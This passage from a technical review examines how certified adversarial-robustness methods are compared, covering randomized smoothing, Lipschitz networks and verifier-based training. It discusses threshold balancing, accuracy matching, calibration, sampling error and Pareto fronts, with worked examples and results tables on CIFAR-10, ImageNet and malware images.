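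The comparison included randomized smoothing with Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform noise, and a deterministic variant of smoothing for the ℓ1 norm. It also included a Lipschitz network with orthogonal layers for ℓ2, a network built from ℓ∞ distances, and the verifier α,β-CROWN, which was run on a much smaller network and plotted as separate points. The evaluation used balanced classes and the first 1,000 test images of each problem.

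In the ℓ1 norm, the feature-convex network matched or beat the other methods on all four problems. On Malimg, its radii were about a hundred times those of randomized smoothing. In ℓ2, its radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In ℓ∞, the distance-based network was clearly ahead on the digits and the clothing. It did no better than guessing on cats and dogs, where Pfrommer and colleagues left it out, and the feature-convex network was comparable to smoothing and α,β-CROWN.

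The formula for the radius helps explain this pattern. For ℓ1 perturbations, the steepness in the denominator is the largest single entry of the gradient, ignoring signs. A classifier of large images tends to depend less on any one pixel, so this entry shrinks as images grow. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the steepness is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which tends to grow with the number of pixels.

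Certification was also faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per cat or dog image, compared with 0.04 for the orthogonal Lipschitz network and 5.8 for Gaussian smoothing. The gap was wider on Malimg, at 0.003 seconds compared with 112.

An ℓ1 radius of r on Malimg means that an attacker cannot escape detection by changing any r bytes of the file. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this is mainly an illustration, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes at once. Inserting one byte near the start of a file can also change many bytes, since it shifts everything after it. The edit distance used by Huang and colleagues counts that insertion as one change, so the radii of the two kinds of malware certificate are not directly comparable.

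The choice of sensitive class can also matter. Without the extra features in φ, the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was about seven points higher when it certified dogs than when it certified cats. On most pairs of MNIST digits, swapping the roles made little difference.

### Weaknesses of the balancing rule

Pfrommer and colleagues balanced the classes on the test set, although they had set aside a fifth of the training data for validation. Fitting the single number τ to the labels of 1,000 test images probably does little harm, but it guarantees that the reported accuracies are nearly equal, even if they would differ on new images. A cleaner procedure would be to choose τ on the validation data and report both test accuracies, even if they differ.

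The 1% tolerance is also tighter than the data can support. With about 500 images per class and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, for one class's accuracy and 2.5 points for the difference between two classes. Two classes whose measured accuracies agree to within a point could easily differ by four or five points in a larger sample. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would require about 3,200 images per class.

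This uncertainty also affects certified accuracy. In the earlier example with μ = 1, both classes have a clean accuracy of 84% at the balanced threshold. A sampling error of 2.3 points in the difference between the two classes' clean accuracies would move the chosen τ by about 0.05 and class 1 certified accuracy at r = 1 by about two points. A gap of about two points between balanced curves is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

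On easy problems, the rule may not determine a single threshold. If every malicious file scores above 3 and every harmless one below −3, both accuracies are 100% for any τ between −3 and 3. With L = 1, the radii at the two ends of this range differ by 6. The malware results of Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice, since the median radius quadrupled with no loss of accuracy. A bisection search stops at the first threshold it finds within the tolerance, so the certified radii can depend on where the search began. Two of the four problems in the 2023 comparison, the digits and Malimg, allow nearly perfect accuracy. For such problems, researchers should explain how they chose among equally balanced thresholds, or report the radii at both ends of the range.

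Equal accuracy may also be a poor choice for the application. Suppose a filter scans 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious. With 84% accuracy on both classes, it catches 84 malicious files and raises about 1,600 false alarms. A real filter would more likely have to keep its false alarm rate below a fixed low limit, such as 1%.

Methods that perform identically at the balanced threshold can perform very differently at that limit. Suppose method A's scores have a mean of 1 for malicious files and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. Method B's means are 1.5 and −1.5, but its scores for harmless files have a standard deviation of 2, so a few harmless files get very high scores. Both methods have L = 1.

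| Method | Threshold rule | Malicious files detected | Harmless files cleared | Certified at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | balanced | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| B | balanced | 84% | 84% | 69% |
| A | 1% false alarms | 37% | 99% | 20% |
| B | 1% false alarms | 5% | 99% | 2% |

The balanced curves coincide at every radius because Γ(r, τ*) is Φ(1 − r) for both methods, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, A detects more than seven times as many malicious files as B. In the ten-file example, the balanced threshold of 0.35 misclassifies a harmless file that τ = 0.2 classifies correctly, and it detects no additional malware, although it enlarges the radii.

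The surface Γ contains the information users need. Someone with a limit on false alarms can take the slice at α₂ = 99% instead of the one at α₁ = α₂. This takes little computation for any method whose certificate is a simple function of a score, including smoothing with a vote threshold.

Balancing also doesn't ensure that different methods are equally accurate. It equalizes accuracy between the two classes of one classifier, but one method may reach 84% on both classes and another 79%, like the stronger and weaker methods in the earlier example. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that balancing allows a direct comparison of certified accuracy curves without considering accuracy on the class that needs no certificates. This is true only if the methods have the same balanced accuracy. In the ℓ∞ comparison on Fashion-MNIST, the distance-based network had the largest radii but slightly lower clean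 accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues printed each method's clean accuracy beside its curve, so readers can at least see the difference.

### More than two classes

With ten classes, the classifier replaces the single threshold with a fixed offset for each class, which it adds to that class's score before picking the highest total. Only the differences between offsets matter, so nine of them can be chosen freely. For a Lipschitz network, the certified radius is still the margin between the two highest totals divided by √2 · L. Raising the offset for cats enlarges the radii of all "cat" predictions and causes some images of other animals to be classified as cats. Huang and colleagues define a similar rule for smoothing, which subtracts a class-specific number from each vote share before choosing the largest.

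Equalising ten clean accuracies in this way would mean adjusting nine offsets together, and easy classes might have to lose a lot of accuracy to help the hardest one. A two-stage system is simpler when only the distinction between malware and harmless software matters. Pfrommer and colleagues describe one in which a certified classifier first decides whether a file is malware, and an ordinary network then names the family. The first stage keeps its single threshold τ. In a trial with 24 malware families, the combined system was 96.5% accurate, and the certified radii differed noticeably between families.

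Published results for ten-class problems usually give a single clean accuracy across all classes, which can hide large differences between them. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images, measured the accuracy of each class after smoothing, and showed that these differences grow with the noise level.

| Noise level | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | Gap |
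|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 points |
| σ = 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 points |
| σ = 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 points |
| σ = 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 points |

Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and the other class lies on both sides of it. For an input at the centre, 95% of the noisy copies stay inside the interval at σ = 0.5, 68% at σ = 1 and just under 50% at σ = 1.5. At the highest noise level, the enclosed class loses the majority vote even at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts it. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that bounded regions also shrink in this way in higher dimensions. They also found that training on noisy images does not necessarily solve the problem. In the one-dimensional example, lowering the enclosed class's vote threshold to 40% would bring it back, so offsets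 can compensate for some of the damage.

Robustness can also differ between classes in methods that don't use smoothing. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a per-class measure of certified robustness, cites work from 2021 in which adversarial training, a defence without certificates, produced gaps of more than 30 points between classes in accuracy under attack. Comparing two methods by overall accuracy can therefore miss differences between classes in either method.

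More recent smoothing results show the same pattern in certified accuracy. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network with simple noise training at σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.12 was 59.4% overall and 36% for the worst class. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 23.4% and 2%.

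These worst-class figures come from only 50 images per class, and choosing the lowest of ten noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. If every class had a true certified accuracy of 59.4%, the lowest measured value would typically be near 49% by chance alone. The observed 36% is well below that, so the gap is very likely real, though perhaps smaller than measured.

Jin and colleagues also propose a remedy, a short period of extra training that penalises the kinds of confusion between classes that contribute most to the worst-class error. At a radius of 0.5, this raised the worst class's certified accuracy from 14% to 20%, while overall certified accuracy fell only slightly, from 41.4% to 41.2%. With 50 images in a class, the six-point improvement is three images.

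## Matching clean accuracy across methods

Class balancing gives the two classes of one classifier the same clean accuracy. Accuracy matching extends this to different methods. Researchers tune each method until the clean accuracies agree before comparing certified radii. Nandi and colleagues showed how much difference this can make. They measured robustness by the average certified radius (ACR), which assigns misclassified images a radius of zero. A few images with very large radii can dominate this average, but a single number makes the effect of matching easy to see.

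### How matching reversed a ranking

Nandi and colleagues compared Gaussian and uniform noise for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, measuring robustness in the ℓ1 norm. Uniform noise takes every value between −λ and λ with equal probability. Earlier theoretical work by Yang and colleagues had found it to be the best choice for ℓ1.

| Noise | σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
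| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

At the same noise level, uniform noise gives the classifier ten points higher clean accuracy but a smaller average certified radius (ACR) than Gaussian noise. The smaller radius seems to contradict the theory, but raising σ to 1.00 for uniform noise removes its accuracy advantage and makes its ACR more than twice that of Gaussian noise.

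The formula for uniform noise explains the low value at σ = 0.25. If the winning class has a vote share of p, the certified ℓ1 radius is

radius = 2λ(p − ½).

The standard deviation of uniform noise is λ/√3, so σ = 0.25 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.433, and even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.433. With 86.4% of images classified correctly, the ACR cannot exceed 0.864 × 0.433, or 0.374. The measured ACR of 0.331 is 88% of that limit. Gaussian noise at the same σ can certify radii up to about 0.95, and about 40% of the images had a certified ℓ1 radius of at least 0.5, compared with none under uniform noise.

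These results come from 500 test images, and the methods' clean accuracies differ by 1.2 points, or six images. Neither the small sample nor the mismatch changes the conclusion. On the full test set, Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.30 had a clean accuracy of 74.3% and an ACR of 0.455, so a closer match would raise the Gaussian ACR by only about 0.02.

Other studies have compared noise types at a common σ. Pfrommer and colleagues balanced the classes of each classifier but used one σ per dataset for Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform noise. Their ranking of the three smoothing methods might therefore change if each used its own σ.

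### Seven matched levels

Nandi and colleagues also proposed their own smoothing method, which trains the base classifier on the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise, with a penalty that keeps predictions similar across the noise types. At test time it takes two votes, one with each kind of noise. If the votes agree, the image gets the larger of the two radii in each norm. If one vote is too close to call, the classifier uses the other, and if the votes disagree, it abstains. The classifier has two noise levels, so there is no obvious σ at which to compare it with ordinary smoothing.

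Its guarantee is slightly weaker than the usual one. Within the larger radius, only one of the two votes is certain to stay the same, and if the other changes, the classifier abstains. An attacker therefore cannot force a different class within that radius, but might be able to make it abstain.

Nandi and colleagues compared the combined method with simple Gaussian training and with consistency training at seven clean accuracies, from 45% to 75% in steps of five points. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows three of the seven levels.

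| Target | Method | Clean accuracy | ℓ1 ACR | ℓ2 ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Gaussian | 45.9% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| 45% | Consistency | 46.0% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 45% | Combined | 45.1% | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| 60% | Gaussian | 60.3% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| 60% | Consistency | 60.5% | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| 60% | Combined | 60.3% | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| 70% | Gaussian | 70.4% | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| 70% | Consistency | 70.8% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
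| 70% | Combined | 70.9% | 0.666 | 0.637 |

The combined method has the highest ℓ1 ACR at all seven levels, exceeding consistency training by 0.018 to 0.062. In ℓ2, the two methods' ACRs differ by at most 0.011, and consistency training is ahead at 70%.

Some of the ℓ1 advantage comes from taking two votes rather than from the new training method. Nandi and colleagues also applied the two-vote certificate to a network with consistency training at σ = 0.5. On 500 images, its ℓ1 ACR rose from 0.702 to 0.720, at a clean accuracy of about 65%. The gap between the methods at the 65% level was only 0.024.

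For simple Gaussian training, ACR peaks at 60% clean accuracy and falls to 0.492 at 45%. Someone who needs at least 45% clean accuracy and cares about ACR would therefore choose the 60% model, which is better on both measures. This suggests treating a clean accuracy target as a minimum, so that no method is compared at a lower accuracy that brings no gain in ACR.

Cohen and colleagues recommended using the same noise level for training and testing, but Nandi and colleagues found that unequal levels can work better.

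| Training method | Training σ | Test σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.9% | 0.492 |
| Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47.0% | 0.531 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 0.545 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.30 | 72.8% | 0.584 |

Reducing the Gaussian network's test noise improved both its clean accuracy and its ACR. But in the comparison at seven levels, both older methods used the same noise for training and testing, while the combined method did not. The Gaussian entry at 45% could therefore have been stronger, although even an ACR of 0.531 is far below the combined method's 0.769.

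Increasing the test noise for the consistency network lowered its clean accuracy by 1.6 points, to 72.8%, and raised its ACR to 0.584. Linear interpolation between the separately trained consistency networks at 74.4% and 70.8% gives an ACR of 0.590 at the same clean accuracy, so changing the test noise achieved nearly the same result without retraining.

### A matching procedure

Nandi and colleagues tune the training and test noise to reach the required clean accuracy with the highest possible ACR, and then compare the methods. A full procedure also has to prevent the test images from influencing the choice of settings:

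1. Choose the norm, the radii and the target clean accuracies before looking at any certified results. The targets should be within reach of every method.
2. Set aside some training images for validation. Train each method at a range of settings, and measure its clean and certified accuracy on the validation images.
3. For each method and target, select the settings with the best certified accuracy among those that reach the target.
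4. Freeze these settings, including any noise level or threshold that applies only at test time.
5. Run each selected model once on the test images.
6. Report each method's clean accuracy beside its certified accuracy, so that readers can see any remaining mismatch. Do not retune the settings to remove it.

Tuning on the test images would overstate certified accuracy, because the setting that scores best is likely to have benefited from chance. If ten settings are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the best-scoring one will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. With 500 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, that is more than three percentage points. The bias is smaller in practice because all the settings are tested on the same images, but it grows with the number of settings. A fair comparison should therefore also give every method a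 similar tuning budget.

If no setting comes close to the target accuracy, researchers can train one model on either side of it and interpolate between their results. With smoothing, a small change in test noise can bring an existing network closer to the target, which takes less compute than training more models.

Some recent work lets each method use its own best noise level. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* tests five values of σ from 0.06 to 0.75 and selects the one with the largest mean certified radius for each method. For a model that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, the paper's new certificate did best at σ = 0.75, with a mean radius of 0.210, while an older method, α-smoothing, did best at σ = 0.06, with a mean radius of 0.120. α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 and above, so comparing the two methods at the same high noise level would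 have been meaningless.

This approach avoids the problem of a shared σ, but it does not match accuracy, because each method may give up a different amount of accuracy to maximise its radii. The paper also selected σ on the same images it used to report results. The highest value tested was 0.75, so the best noise level for the new method may be higher still. In a second experiment, on estimating age from photographs, every method did best at 0.75, which was again the highest value tested.

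### Settings for each family of methods

The compute needed to match clean accuracy depends on whether the setting being adjusted applies during training or afterwards. The table lists the main settings and the usual effect of raising each one.

| Family | Setting | Effect on clean accuracy | New training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Training noise σ | Lowers it | Yes |
| Randomized smoothing | Test noise σ | Usually lowers it | No, but every image needs a new vote |
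| Randomized smoothing | Weight of the consistency penalty | Lowers it | Yes |
| Lipschitz networks | Temperature that multiplies the scores | Raises it | Yes |
| Lipschitz networks | Margin offset in the loss | Lowers it | Yes |
| Lipschitz networks | Lipschitz constant allowed in training | Raises it | Yes |
| Training for a verifier | Weight κ of the ordinary loss | Raises it | Yes |
| Training for a verifier | Training radius | Lowers it | Yes |

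Most of these settings require training a new network for each operating point. *LipSSD*, for example, trains several object detectors at different temperatures to trace the trade-off. The temperature applies only to the classification loss, not the localization loss.

Brau and colleagues describe a common loss for Lipschitz networks that has both a margin offset m and a temperature t. During training, it subtracts m from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by t and applies the standard cross-entropy loss. The offset makes the network's task harder, because the correct class must now win by m just to draw level. A typical choice is

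m = √2 · L · ε,

which is exactly the margin that certifies a radius of ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the offset is about 0.20.

Papers use the word temperature in two opposite ways. In the loss that Brau and colleagues describe, t divides the scores, so a high temperature favours large radii. In *LipSSD* and *Pay attention to your loss*, the temperature multiplies the scores, so a high value favours accuracy. Anyone reusing a published value needs to check which convention the paper follows.

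Default settings can also make a method look worse than it is. *Pay attention to your loss* notes that common software sets the temperature to 1 by default, and argues that this partly explains the poor reported accuracy of Lipschitz networks. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The same paper describes another loss for two-class problems, known as HKR:

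loss = −y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x)).

Here f(x) is the score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. With α = 0, training only widens the average margin. As α grows, the second term dominates, and training concentrates on images whose margin is below m. Both α and m therefore affect the trade-off, so a thorough search has to cover them together.

### Two meanings of calibration

Choosing a noise level that gives 75% clean accuracy sets the classifier's operating point. This is calibration in the sense of adjusting an instrument to a reference value. In statistics, however, a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

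Calibrated confidence does not imply any particular clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always predicts the same class with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 10% of the time. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) use "calibrated" differently in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, to describe their proposed loss, which adjusts its penalties to the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

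A popular way to calibrate confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by a number T. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show that this leaves the certified radii of a Lipschitz network unchanged. Both the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor:

(margin / T) / (√2 · L / T) = margin / (√2 · L).

In the earlier example with top scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and L = 1, the radius was 0.35. With only two classes, the network's confidence in its answer is 62%. Dividing the scores by T = 0.1 turns them into 9 and 4 and raises the confidence to more than 99%. But the Lipschitz constant also rises to 10, so the radius, 5/(10√2), is still 0.35. The order of the scores is also the same, so clean accuracy does not change. A program that rescaled the scores without updating L would report radii ten times too large.

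Scaling during training has a different effect because it changes what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained networks with various Lipschitz constants and found that a constant of about 32 gave the best-calibrated confidence. When they instead trained a network with a constant of 1 and multiplied its scores afterwards, a factor of only about 1.85 gave the best calibration. They attribute the difference mainly to the network with a constant of 1 being much less accurate.

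The LiST training method uses confidence to choose an operating point automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best T on held-out images and divides the allowed Lipschitz constant by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so its constraint becomes tighter. The constant settled at the same level from four different starting values. This is a principled way to choose an operating point for one method, but it does not match accuracy across methods, because two calibrated networks can have very different clean accuracies. LiST can still reach other operating points by varying the margin offset.

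Rescaling after training does affect certificates that average probabilities. Some versions of randomized smoothing average the base classifier's probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Here p is the winning class's average probability, and Φ⁻¹(p) can still change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, as Brau and colleagues explain. The radius in a two-class problem is therefore still σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

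Suppose the base classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.4 on the other 20%. Lowering T sharpens these probabilities, pushing them towards 0 or 1.

| T | Probabilities of class 1 | Average | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 and 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| close to 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The radius more than doubles without any retraining. Sharpening a Lipschitz network also raises L, which cancels the gain, but here the limit of 1/σ stays the same.

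Sharpening can also change the predicted class. If class 1 has a probability of 0.99 on 40% of the copies and 0.45 on the rest, its average is 0.67 and it is predicted. With T close to 0, its average falls to 0.40 and it is no longer predicted. For these certificates, T is a trade-off setting that researchers should fix before the test. When smoothing counts votes, T has no effect, because dividing the scores by a positive number never changes which one is highest.

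### How close a match needs to be

Sampling error limits how closely researchers can match two methods' clean accuracies. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 500 test images and 0.4 points with 10,000. If the two methods are tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 2.7 points with 500 images per method and 0.6 points with 10,000.

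Testing both methods on the same images reduces this error. Images that both methods get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the share of images that only the first method classifies correctly, and c the share that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is b − c. With n test images, its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

Suppose both methods are 75% accurate, and each correctly classifies 5% of the images that only it gets right, so b and c are both 5%. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points for 500 images and 0.3 points for 10,000, about half what it would be if the methods were tested on separate sets of images. The same formula applies to certified accuracy if b and c count the images that only one method certifies correctly. It requires each method's result for every image, which a table of averages does not provide.

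The effect of a mismatch depends on how steep the trade-off is. In Nandi and colleagues' results for consistency training, ACR barely changes between clean accuracies of 46% and 56%, but between 71% and 74% it falls by about 0.03 for every point of clean accuracy gained. A one-point mismatch would therefore hardly matter at 50%, but at 72% its effect would be larger than every ℓ2 difference they found between consistency training and their combined method.

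With 500 images, an error of 1.9 points in clean accuracy would correspond to an ACR error of about 0.05 on that steep part of the curve. This is larger than most of the combined method's ℓ1 advantages, but about a tenth of the gap between uniform and Gaussian noise. Using the full test set reduces the ACR error to about 0.01, which is still as large as the biggest ℓ2 difference.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test images. Retraining a method from a different random starting point also changes its accuracy, so measuring small differences between methods requires several training runs of each.

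### Differences that remain after matching

Two methods with the same clean accuracy can differ in network size, training data and computing time. In their 2023 comparison on two-class problems, Pfrommer and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units. The smoothing methods used much larger standard image networks, either ResNet-18 or a Wide ResNet with 40 layers. On the cats-and-dogs problem, the smoothing networks trained for 1,200 passes through the data, compared with 150 for most other methods.

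Pfrommer and colleagues chose the small network because verification time grows exponentially with network size. Verifiers do have this limitation, and restricting every method to a 200-unit network would have handicapped smoothing for no practical reason. But the result is for α,β-CROWN on a tiny network, so it is weak evidence about networks trained for certification, such as those in the 2026 trial by Ladner and colleagues.

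The LipNeXt results show how much network size and training data can affect accuracy. Hu and colleagues compare their networks with earlier Lipschitz networks, including BRONet and AOL, on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | r = 36/255 | r = 72/255 | r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
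| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO layers | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

BRONet and the smallest LipNeXt happen to have nearly the same clean accuracy and size. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher by 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points at the three radii. With 10,000 test images, the first difference is within sampling error, but the last is about five standard errors even without a paired comparison. This is good evidence for the LipNeXt design at larger radii.

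At the largest radius, AOL has the highest certified accuracy of the networks trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is about ten points below that of the smallest LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues point out this trade-off. To find out which design is better at 72% clean accuracy, someone would have to retrain LipNeXt with settings that favour larger radii.

Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raises clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter network raises its certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6 points, more than three times LipNeXt's lead over BRONet in the matched comparison. A network with the older BRO layers, trained with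 generated images, also beats this LipNeXt trained without them on all four measures, despite having about a quarter of the parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

With generated images, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt has higher clean and certified accuracy than the 256-million-parameter one. Both accuracies also rise with size on ImageNet, where Hu and colleagues trained networks with one and two billion parameters. The ImageNet results use a radius of 36/255 and no generated images.

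| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt has higher clean and certified accuracy than BRONet, so these trained networks can be ranked without matching their clean accuracy. It is harder to attribute the gain to LipNeXt's design, because the larger LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet. BRONet also reaches 40.7% certified accuracy with generated images, which narrows the gap.

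Model size alone has a large effect on certified accuracy at a radius of 1. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4% at this radius, about eight points above LiResNet, which has 51 million parameters. In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt's layers four times wider while keeping its depth fixed, and certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

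LipNeXt compares more favourably on computing time. Its one-billion-parameter network takes less time per pass than BRONet because its operations are simpler and run reliably at low numerical precision. Comparing the methods at equal training time, rather than equal size, would account for this advantage. The better choice depends on whether memory or training time is scarcer for the user.

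## Comparing whole trade-off fronts

Comparing methods at one clean accuracy helps users who need roughly that accuracy. To help other users too, researchers can plot every pair of clean and certified accuracy that each method reaches. Certified accuracy is measured at one chosen radius, so each radius needs its own plot.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One operating point dominates another if its clean accuracy and certified robustness are both at least as high and at least one is higher. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto front.

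| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Q | 76% | 52% | Yes |
| R | 72% | 50% | No, Q dominates it |
| S | 70% | 56% | Yes |
| T | 64% | 57% | Yes |

Q is better than R on both measures, so nobody has a reason to use R. The choice among the other four depends on how much clean accuracy a user needs. A user who needs at least 75% can use P or Q, and Q has the higher certified accuracy.

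Plotting two fronts together allows a matched comparison at every level of clean accuracy. Suppose method B has three points on its front: U (75% clean, 48% certified), V (69%, 58%) and W (62%, 62%). For a user who needs at least 75% clean accuracy, A offers 52% certified accuracy and B offers 48%. For a user who needs only 65%, A offers 56% and B offers 58%. The fronts cross between 69% and 70% clean accuracy, so A is better for users who need 70% or more, and B is better for users who can accept 69% or less.

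The combined front of the two sets of points is P, Q, S, V and W. It excludes U, which Q dominates, and T, which V dominates. Both methods have points on the combined front, so both belong to the state of the art.

A measured front includes only the settings that somebody tried. Better tuning could push it outwards, so a fair comparison requires tuning every method thoroughly.

### Four training methods and their settings

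The most detailed studies of fronts examine networks trained so that a verifier can certify them, with perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Computing this exactly takes too long, so training methods use two estimates. An attack gives the adversarial loss, which may be too low because the attack can miss the worst perturbation. Bounds on the network's scores give the verified loss, which may be too high because the bounds can include outputs that no allowed perturbation produces.

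A small calculation shows why interval bounds are loose. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts a + b between −4 and 4. But a + b equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, describe a small network in which the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one. The interval bounds allow it to score 0.6 above, so they cannot prove that the network is robust.

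Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains on the verified loss despite this looseness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that, with a suitable loss and schedule, the network adapts during training until the bounds become tight. This adaptation lowers clean accuracy. The weight of the ordinary loss, κ, controls the trade-off, as in the earlier comparison of FastIBP with ACERT.

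*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which keeps the interval bounds for the inner layers but computes tighter bounds for the final scores. CROWN-IBP also uses κ, and it adds a setting, β, that controls the weight of the tighter bounds.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, first attacks the image and then applies IBP to a small box around the perturbed image. The box's radius is λ times the full radius. With λ = 0.1 and a full radius of 2/255, each pixel in the box can vary by 0.2 brightness levels in either direction instead of 2. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary IBP, and values near 0 give adversarial training, so raising λ usually trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A low SABR loss does not prove that the network is robust, because the small box omits most of the allowed perturbations. The final certificates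 are unaffected, because a verifier checks the finished network over the full region.

MTL-IBP comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. It adds the two estimates of the worst-case loss:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · verified loss.

Raising α puts more weight on being easy to verify. Even a small α can matter because the verified loss may be very large. If the adversarial loss is 1 and the verified loss is 50, α = 0.01 gives a total of 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49, about a third of which comes from the verified loss.

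De Palma and colleagues argue that a method's ability to move smoothly between the two losses matters more than its exact formula. In their experiments, a closer approximation of the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better trade-off. They also note that the best α is larger when the verifier is less precise.

### Testing the methods under common conditions

Researchers often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers, even if those papers used a different verifier or time limit. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) instead ran six certified training methods themselves, with the same code, seven-layer network and random seed. They verified every network with MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They also fixed errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a group of images.

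For each method, they tried a grid of settings, which took up to 250 training runs by Kaulen and colleagues' count. The table compares the results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 with those in the original papers.

| Method | Clean, earlier papers | Certified, earlier papers | Clean, common conditions | Certified, common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% | 52.9% | 67.5% | 56.0% |
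| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% | 63.2% | 78.8% | 64.4% |

Certified accuracy rose for all four methods. At a radius of 8/255, much of the newer methods' advantage in certified accuracy disappeared. In the earlier papers, MTL-IBP led IBP by 0.47 points, but under the same conditions it led by 0.13 points, which is smaller than the variation between random seeds. MTL-IBP still had almost six points more clean accuracy. At 2/255, it kept a lead of more than eight points in certified accuracy.

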